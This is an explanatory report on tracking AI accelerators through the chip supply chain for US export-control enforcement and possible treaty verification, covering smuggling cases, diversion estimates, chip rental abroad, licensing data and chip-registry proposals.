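# Monitoring AI Chips at Supply-Chain Chokepoints, and Resistance from Incumbents

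## What AI chip monitoring is and where it could be done

AI chip monitoring means tracking how many AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor, such as one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, built to do the very large number of simple calculations needed to train and run artificial intelligence. Only a few firms make these chips, which travel as physical goods with paperwork, so governments and researchers have proposed counting them at the factory, inspecting them at borders and checking on them after delivery. Some of this already happens under US export law, but most of it remains a proposal.

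*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are easier to monitor and control than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, whereas chips are scarce physical goods. Suppliers can refuse to supply them, and inspectors can count them and measure how fast they run. A large AI project is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A small number of firms also control several steps in making the chips. The paper explores policies including an international registry of AI chips, though its nineteen authors disagreed about which policies would be desirable. It also warns that better algorithms may let people do dangerous things with little computing power, and that controls give buyers an incentive to evade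 them or build their own supply chain.

### Two purposes

The nearer purpose is to enforce US export controls, which keep the best American AI chips from certain foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of sensitive goods, tries to catch diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten ways to check for diversion that could be working within about a year, from audits of shipping papers to short-notice requests that a customer send a chip back. In their view, a check doesn't have to be foolproof to be worth having, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive.

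The other purpose is to verify compliance with a possible future international agreement on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. One common approach sets a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and monitors every collection of chips that exceeds it. The paper divides the work into three jobs: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that no one has declared.

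Avellar and Grunewald treat export enforcement as a chance to test tools for a later treaty. That is reasonable for the tools themselves, but the two tasks differ considerably. An export agency watches sales to particular buyers, whereas a treaty inspector would have to account for American chips as well as Chinese ones, including millions already installed. A few thousand smuggled chips are tolerable when the aim is to slow a rival down, but they could be a breach of a treaty meant to keep everyone under a threshold. BIS can work from US companies' filings, but it is hard to imagine another great power accepting a count that BIS kept alone.

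Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about tracking new production. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles that account for much of the difficulty.

### Following one chip

A chip such as Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer the company's best, begins as a set of design files. Few firms design chips of this class, and Nvidia and AMD are the two whose products appear in US licensing decisions. At this stage there are no physical chips to count, but an outsider could still learn who the designer is, because the factory has to know its customer.

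The factory almost certainly belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in this work. An observer at the factory could count silicon wafers and match them to the designers who ordered them.

Packaging comes next, joining the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make that memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging method, with no rival at comparable scale or yield. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) lists packaging and memory among the supplies that have struggled to keep pace with demand. Finished chips leave this stage as separate objects, so it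 is the earliest point at which a monitor could number and track each one. A monitor could also check a packager's output against its memory deliveries, which limit how many accelerators it can make.

After packaging, chips reach customers by more routes. Some large customers buy from Nvidia directly, while others buy complete machines from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which combine the chips with other companies' components. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain when senators asked him about smuggling on 3 December 2026. A monitor at the server builder could record the serial numbers of the chips in each machine and who ordered it.

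Still other customers buy through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), which sell mainly to resellers and rarely to the final customer. The resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. At this stage an auditor can examine mostly documents, such as purchase orders, invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts, which together form a chain of custody showing who was responsible for an item at each step. Avellar and Grunewald think that following every chip through this network is not feasible and suggest tracing a random sample. Even then, they rate the method's effectiveness as low because smugglers forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures.

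The number of firms matters less at the US border, because their declarations all go into one system. The exporter or its freight forwarder must file the shipment's details electronically before the goods leave, and receives a number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read these filings, though the public cannot. However, a filing records only what the exporter chose to declare, and a server that a builder in Asia assembles around a chip from Taiwan may reach its buyer without passing through a US port.

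Less is known about a chip once it reaches a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on counts by the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. A determined government could find more, since Epoch looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, but they may miss smaller ones. Someone inside a facility can learn more by reading the serial numbers off the machines.

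At the last stage, customers rent access to chips. Many data centres belong to cloud companies, including neoclouds, which are newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. A tenant receives a login, so customs officers have no goods to inspect. Only the provider's records show who the tenant is and how much capacity it uses, and nobody has a full list of tenants.

### Chokepoints and checkpoints

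A chokepoint is a stage in the supply chain that nearly all the goods must pass through and that few firms or places control. A checkpoint is a place where an official or contractor examines goods or papers. A chokepoint doesn't necessarily have a checkpoint, though writers on the subject often assume it does.

An inspector counting finished chips at TSMC's packaging lines would have both. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspections of chip factories. Current US law goes less far, requiring manufacturers to examine their own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for chip factories and for firms that package and test chips. Under these rules, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled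 data-centre chip unless it has accepted grounds for treating it otherwise. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of a further rule of November 2026, explains that manufacturers now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Designers based in some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorized. Because TSMC does almost all of this manufacturing, a duty on TSMC alone covers nearly every design in the world.

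In January 2026, BIS created a new checkpoint by requiring exporters who want a licence to sell the H200 and similar chips to China to first have an independent laboratory in the United States confirm the chips' performance. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) bars the laboratory from any financial interest in the parties and lets it choose which chips to test from each batch. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, a chip made abroad would have to be imported before it could be exported. The laboratory is not a chokepoint for the chip trade as a whole, because it tests only chips whose sellers have applied for a licence, and smugglers would bypass it. Its tests also measure only what a chip can do, not where it will end up.

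### Who needs permission, and who is liable

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its main powers, which it uses through the Export Administration Regulations. A licence is BIS's permission for an export that these rules would otherwise forbid. The exporter applies with details of the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. Applicants should expect a refusal if the standard of review is a "presumption of denial", but they have a chance under "case-by-case" review.

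Until January 2026, applications to export the H200 to China faced a presumption of denial. The new policy allows case-by-case review of the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. In addition to the laboratory test, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed half of what US customers have received, and that the Chinese recipient screens for unauthorised remote users. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, licensing data released by a House committee showed approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But approvals are a poor guide to deliveries. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips.

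The set of buyers who need a licence has changed several times since the first controls of October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce that May. The remaining rules covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), plus any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operated. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence even though a Singaporean firm did not.

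The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, closed much of that gap. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence, because the bureau considers diversion more likely there, but exempted buyers whose parent company is American. The rule also covers rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) puts that threshold at roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service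 outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also urged Congress to pass a law giving it this authority, so its power to act without one may be challenged.

Below, a "barred" user is one that cannot lawfully obtain the chips, or now rent them in quantity, without a licence. BIS grants some of these licences, so a barred user may still get lawful access.

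Liability is the part of the law that matters most for monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Knowledge can be established without a confession. Warning signs in a transaction, which BIS calls red flags, oblige the seller to ask questions, and a seller may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. Foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and usually extradition.

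The November rule applies the same test to rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) stresses that the rule depends on what the seller knew at the time of the transaction. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant afterwards, its owner or operator must get the licence. Sellers are expected to keep records of how the data centre vets its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a data centre's refusal to provide that information as a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the stricter reading that the refusal creates a presumption that the seller knows of a forbidden use.

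A knowledge standard, under which a seller's liability depends on what it knew, gives sellers mixed motives about monitoring. A company that receives regular reports of its chips' locations will find it harder to plead ignorance when some turn up in the wrong country. This issue already matters for Nvidia, whose chips kept reaching a Singapore customer after the company had put that customer on a block list, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

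### The argument in seven premises

The case for monitoring AI chips at chokepoints depends on more than a concentrated industry. It has seven premises, and strength in some can make up for weakness in others. For instance, good factory records would reduce the harm from weak border checks. But nothing can make up for an agency that receives the reports and doesn't use them.

1. **Barred users depend on goods that an outsider can watch.** If they can rent computing power unnoticed, or get enough of it from Chinese-made chips, an exact count of Nvidia's exports says little about what they can do.
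2. **Because few firms make AI chips, a monitor can count every one.** Concentration makes a count at the factory plausible. A chip registry, meaning a record of each chip's identity, owner and location, must also stay accurate through every later sale.
3. **Border checks find diverted goods at a tolerable cost.** Inspectors have to pick out the few bad shipments without holding up the many good ones.
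4. **Somebody can verify where a chip is after delivery.** Candidates include visits, video inspections and timing how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place.
5. **Somebody can pay the checkers without making them dependent on the firms they check.** BIS has a small budget, and private auditors, the usual substitute, need a client.
6. **The affected firms neither block the scheme nor take it over.** Chipmakers, server builders and cloud companies stand to lose sales, and they also hold most of the information that a monitor would need.
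7. **The agency acts on what it finds.** Avellar and Grunewald make the point about their own ten methods, which can detect a violation but leave the investigation and the penalty to someone else.

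## How barred buyers get computing power

A company that US law bars from buying the best AI chips can still get computing power in four ways. It can buy smuggled chips, rent chips in someone else's data centre abroad, buy a chip model that BIS has agreed to license, or use Chinese-designed chips, made either in China or by a foreign factory that a front company has deceived. Nearly all the public evidence concerns Chinese buyers. The routes differ considerably in whether they depend on goods that an outsider can watch.

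### Smuggling

Smugglers usually import chips lawfully into a country where the buyer needs no licence and then ship them on, so they rarely need to sneak them past American customs. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or a similar country that imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them to China, after which the shell company disappears. He says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The paperwork for the first leg can look entirely in order, and the second leg runs between two foreign countries. The dealer who receives the chips in China can sell them legally there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

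Prosecutors allege this pattern on a very large scale in their case against three men connected with Super Micro, the American server builder. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors filed the indictment in a federal court in New York on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) lists the case number as 1:26-cr-00100-ER. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them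 through its facilities in Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The accused allegedly forged records to convince Super Micro's compliance staff that the buyer had kept the servers, and set out replicas for inspectors to find.

Prosecutors in this case put the Southeast Asian company's purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. They specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. For the remainder, they claim only that "most" of the servers went the same way, in a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes. These are still allegations. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun on the day the court unsealed the indictment, while Chang remained a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it pointed out the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues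 Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

In a case that became public in December 2025, some chips left directly from American warehouses. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That total includes attempted exports, and agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider investigation. Epoch AI, working from the plea deal, counts only 1,776 of Hsu's chips as having reached China.

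Two other men in the same investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, face charges that no court has tested. Prosecutors accuse Gong's group of using straw buyers who posed as American customers, or as customers in countries where exports need no licence. Workers in several US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels from an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and declared the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. If the charges are true, an inspector who opened one of those boxes before export would have had a good chance of noticing the deception.

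Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a harder case because prosecutors have not taken it beyond an investigation. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in China. They could also have been in storage, since servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026. To allow for an innocent explanation, Epoch AI sets the low end of its estimate for Megaspeed at zero.

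Nvidia's own inquiry into Megaspeed also stalled over the boxes. Huang testified that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He said Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, but that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He conceded that others had smuggled servers containing Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had claimed there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

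In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. He denied only that Nvidia knew of diversion, and the law holds sellers liable based on that knowledge. Many chips could still have been diverted without Nvidia knowing. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

Several investigations remain open. Commerce Department agents looked into Megaspeed for months and handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List,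 its register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The listing is an administrative decision and doesn't establish guilt. The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas, though an unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) said investigators don't regard the company as a target.

### How many chips smugglers move

The most cited estimate is that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The figure is the result of a Monte Carlo simulation, not a count of chips. The simulation repeatedly draws a plausible random value for each unknown quantity and calculates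 the total, and the range is the spread of those totals.

CNAS models two smuggling methods. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders or chipmakers, and divert a share of what they buy. The model's inputs include the number of smuggling operations and a volume for each, which CNAS took from press reports where it could.

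The range is wide because those inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI reused several of them in its own model, which assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 7,800 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. The number of vendors varies about fourfold, but the volume per vendor varies almost sixtyfold, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much a typical vendor sells. The published range is narrower because both inputs are rarely extreme at once.

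Grunewald and Fist looked for corroboration in Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and a Chinese start-up founder had separately guessed that the country had more than 100,000. Grunewald and Fist call the listings data patchy and probably unreliable, which seems right, since dealers have reason to exaggerate their stock. They still write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is odd because their own simulation gives a substantial chance of fewer. In October 2023 they had given even odds that more than 12,500 would be smuggled in 2024, assuming that smugglers made a concerted effort.

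Epoch AI published a broader estimate in April 2026. It covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025 and is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total and roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. One was to add up known allegations of diversion, discount them for error, and scale up the sum to account for undetected smuggling. The other was to multiply the number of Chinese dealers by the sales per dealer, much as CNAS had done.

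Epoch's diversion figure scales up known allegations that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of these, or nearly nine-tenths, and neither case has produced a verdict. To scale up the total, Epoch guesses that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25%, partly because researchers find similar rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch says the evidence doesn't settle which end of that range is closer to the truth.

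The two estimates roughly agree, with medians of 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the resale estimate shares inputs with the CNAS model. Averaging the two also makes the combined range narrower than either range alone. Despite these doubts, the trade is large. Even at the low end of Epoch's range, smugglers had moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and at the high end, smuggling exceeded all legal sources combined.

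Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks for them, not months. If barred buyers had faced a serious obstacle, they would have paid a large premium. Epoch's notes give a bigger markup, with resale prices that can reach 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Of the two deals for which Epoch lists both prices, one roughly doubled the manufacturer's price ($103 million against $50 million) and the other added about a quarter ($230 million against $180 million). These figures may not conflict with Grunewald and Fist's, since a legal American buyer can also pay a reseller more than the manufacturer charges.

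### Renting chips abroad

Barred buyers can rent computing power without importing any chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, describes how this business grew. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't spell out whether selling computing time to that entity counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, because companies there were building data centres to serve Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but smuggling them carried a risk of prison, while renting them out from Malaysia appeared to be legal.

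Neither smuggling estimate includes rented computing power, and no public data show how much Chinese companies rent. So the claim that smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power covers only chips inside the country.

The rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 tries to control rental by requiring a licence to supply data centres that rent restricted companies more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The National Law Review explains that a data centre can't avoid the rule by splitting the work among its own sites, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres that share computing resources or workloads. Putting an intermediary between the data centre and the Chinese customer doesn't avoid it either. Katten adds that the rule also covers customers who train or provide AI models on behalf of restricted companies, which would otherwise have been an obvious way around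 it.

Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule's start on 19 November, to get a licence. Those without one risk losing access to future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social networks show their users. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

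The bureau also maintains that this kind of rental has been illegal since October 2023, a claim that the National Law Review commentator mocks and that is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice. The claim may also lead some data centre operators to say nothing, because applying for a licence for an existing Chinese tenant would mean telling BIS about conduct it now calls a past violation.

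The ability to split a rental between providers looks like a more basic weakness. If a Chinese company rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres, none of them crosses the threshold. This wouldn't suit training one large model, which needs chips close together, but it would do for the many smaller jobs that make up much of the demand for AI computing.

Checking a chip's location doesn't reveal whether a barred buyer is renting it, because rented chips stay where the paperwork lists them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location doesn't show which. IANS reported in December 2026 that some overseas neoclouds must now use a tool to verify their chips' locations for Nvidia, and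 that tool has the same limit. Only the provider knows who has logged in, and it may know only the name of a recently registered company. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use would make it easier to estimate how much capacity a provider has to rent, but wouldn't identify its customers.

### Licensed sale

Licensed sales leave the fullest record, because each one begins with an application to BIS. That record is normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published part of it under a power the Export Control Reform Act gives him. According to committee figures reported by Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about a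 quarter. Other news reports round this number to "879,000" or "nearly 900,000".

The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips. Tencent could buy about 150,000, half from each maker, ByteDance a similar total, and Alibaba 75,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) adds 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 31% of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to the Chinese military. The Commerce Department says it followed the January 2026 rule.

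Hardly any of the approved chips had arrived. Mathur lists the orders as "not shipped". Outlook India reports that by May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received one, and that in July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have given China more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025, since an H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100 and the MI325X is in the same class.

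China's government also limits legal chip sales. In July 2025, Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, but Beijing then restricted imports of it. China had bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the American ban that April, equal to about 220,000 H100s by Epoch's count, so Chinese buyers can get a lot of computing power legally when both governments allow it.

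In 2021 the committee released records of 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. BIS objected then too, replying that approved licences were not enough to show what the two companies had received, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The agency had an interest in saying so, but it was right, and the 2026 figures support its point. To know what China got through licensing, outsiders need shipping records, which Congress hasn't released.

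H200s licensed for export to China must pass through a laboratory in the United States, so they can be physically checked before they leave. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. BIS can therefore be fairly sure how many licensed chips a company like Tencent received, but much less sure what happened to them afterward.

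### Chinese chips and foreign factories

BIS put Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, on the Entity List in 2019. Huawei allegedly still obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. That is about fourteen times CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, though Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so the difference in computing power is smaller. TSMC reported a possible breach of the rules to the US government in October 2024, and a US investigation followed.

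TSMC made, tested and shipped these chips openly, and the only false thing was the customer's name on the order. Nearly all the world's advanced chips pass through this chokepoint, which had no effective check on who was really buying them. BIS has since required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is controlled and, from November 2026, to get a licence before supplying many designers. Both measures depend on TSMC finding out who its customers really are.

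No outside inspector sees chips made inside China at any stage. The main reason to discount them has been their small number. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, from July 2025, gives an estimate of 200,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips from SMIC that year, against more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy. The Chinese figure assumes that SMIC would only repeat its 2024 output, and the comparison appears in an account of a letter from a congressman arguing against chip sales. Two months later, Transformer reported that China planned to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. These figures predate 2026, so they can't show whether it did.

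The chips Chinese developers chose are a better guide to quality. Of 22 notable AI models developed only in China by early 2025, two had been trained on Chinese chips, according to Epoch AI data cited by Grunewald and Fist. The controls also give Beijing a reason to change this, and CSIS points out that Beijing has used them to justify large investments in domestic chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. As Chinese factories improve, monitors will learn less about China's computing power by counting American chips.

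### What a physical check can reach

Physical checks work best against smuggling, because a smuggled chip was first sold lawfully to a named buyer, and someone can go to the buyer's address and ask to see it. This is how the 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites were noticed. Checks can also cover licensed chips until they enter China, and Huawei's orders at TSMC if they examine the customer as well as the wafers. They help only indirectly with rental. A monitor can establish that a data centre in Johor holds 20,000 chips, which is a reason to ask who rents them, but finding out requires the provider's accounts. Checks cannot cover SMIC's output without an agreement that lets inspectors into Chinese factories.

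Buyers can also switch between these routes, so closing one will push them towards the others. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips reached China in about three months, by the Financial Times' count, and grey-market demand appeared to fall when the restriction ended. The boom in Southeast Asian data centres followed the tightening of 2023. If a scheme stopped all smuggling, much of the demand would probably move to data centres in countries where nobody checks tenants, and the scheme's value would then depend on the November rule.

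Still, the premise that barred users depend on goods an outsider can watch holds up better than the rental loophole alone would suggest. Smuggled, rented and licensed chips nearly all come from the same few designers and the same Taiwanese manufacturer, as did Huawei's 2 million. A Chinese firm that rents Nvidia's newest processors in Malaysia depends on physical chips as much as one that has them smuggled into Shenzhen, though another company holds them. For the most advanced chips, which China can't yet make for itself, an accurate record of who holds what would at least help an enforcement agency identify which rental companies to question.

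## Counting chips from the factory onward

No government keeps a list of every AI chip and its current holder, though one would answer many of the questions that smuggling investigators now ask too late. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many it still has, and that the bureau's general record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep an inventory. The exception was data centres that BIS had approved in advance as "validated end users", which had to log their chips and report twice a year. The November 2026 rule removed that programme, according to Holland & Knight.

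The premise that a monitor can count every chip mostly holds when chips leave the factory. It holds much less well in the years afterwards, because the record then depends on every dealer, data centre and owner who handles a chip, and a concentrated industry doesn't reduce their number.

### What a registry would be for

Registry proposals share most of their mechanics and differ mainly in purpose, which decides how complete the list has to be.

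Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to enforce limits on the training of large AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and an inspector, whom Shavit calls the verifier, would later use the snapshots to reconstruct what a company or country had been training. The method fails if the company or country has chips the verifier doesn't know about, so Shavit also calls for a directory of chip owners. The directory has to be nearly complete, because a cheat would use the chips missing from it.

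Sastry and colleagues proposed a broader international registry in 2024. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would use the ledger to find diverted chips and work out who was liable. Governments would also learn how much computing power each company or country had.

American proposals mostly have the narrower aim of enforcing export controls. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* proposes a chip registry because the Chinese military needs "mere days" to set up a shell company, while investigators can take years to uncover the smuggling, if they ever do. Sellers would register each sale with BIS and report any second-hand sale, loss or destruction. Officials would then check at random whether registered owners still had their chips.

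In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, evaluated a similar American rule. It argued that BIS could begin with two or three American vendors, since Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips and most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. The group meant this as reassurance, but a registry that starts at the first sale would never list a chip that a cloud company designs for its own data centres, so the first entry has to come from the factory.

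Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks reports from a minimum of six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He would then add a chain of custody with random audits. The six would cover a large share of the world's chips, but they are the holders least likely to lose track of them. The list omits the companies at the centre of the smuggling allegations, as well as the server builders, distributors and neoclouds. Belfield also described diversion as "relatively small and insignificant", a common view in September 2024 that is hard to defend after the later estimates.

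Treaties require the most from a registry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China might check on each other, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Secret sites are hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many places, so even a site with 5,000 chips could matter. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a global registry as part of a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop dangerous training runs by cutting off the hardware.

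Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals in 2026 and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of production. They judge that tracking would be technically sufficient to keep new chips out of unmonitored hands if governments refused by default any transfer outside the monitored group and halted production at any factory they couldn't track.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

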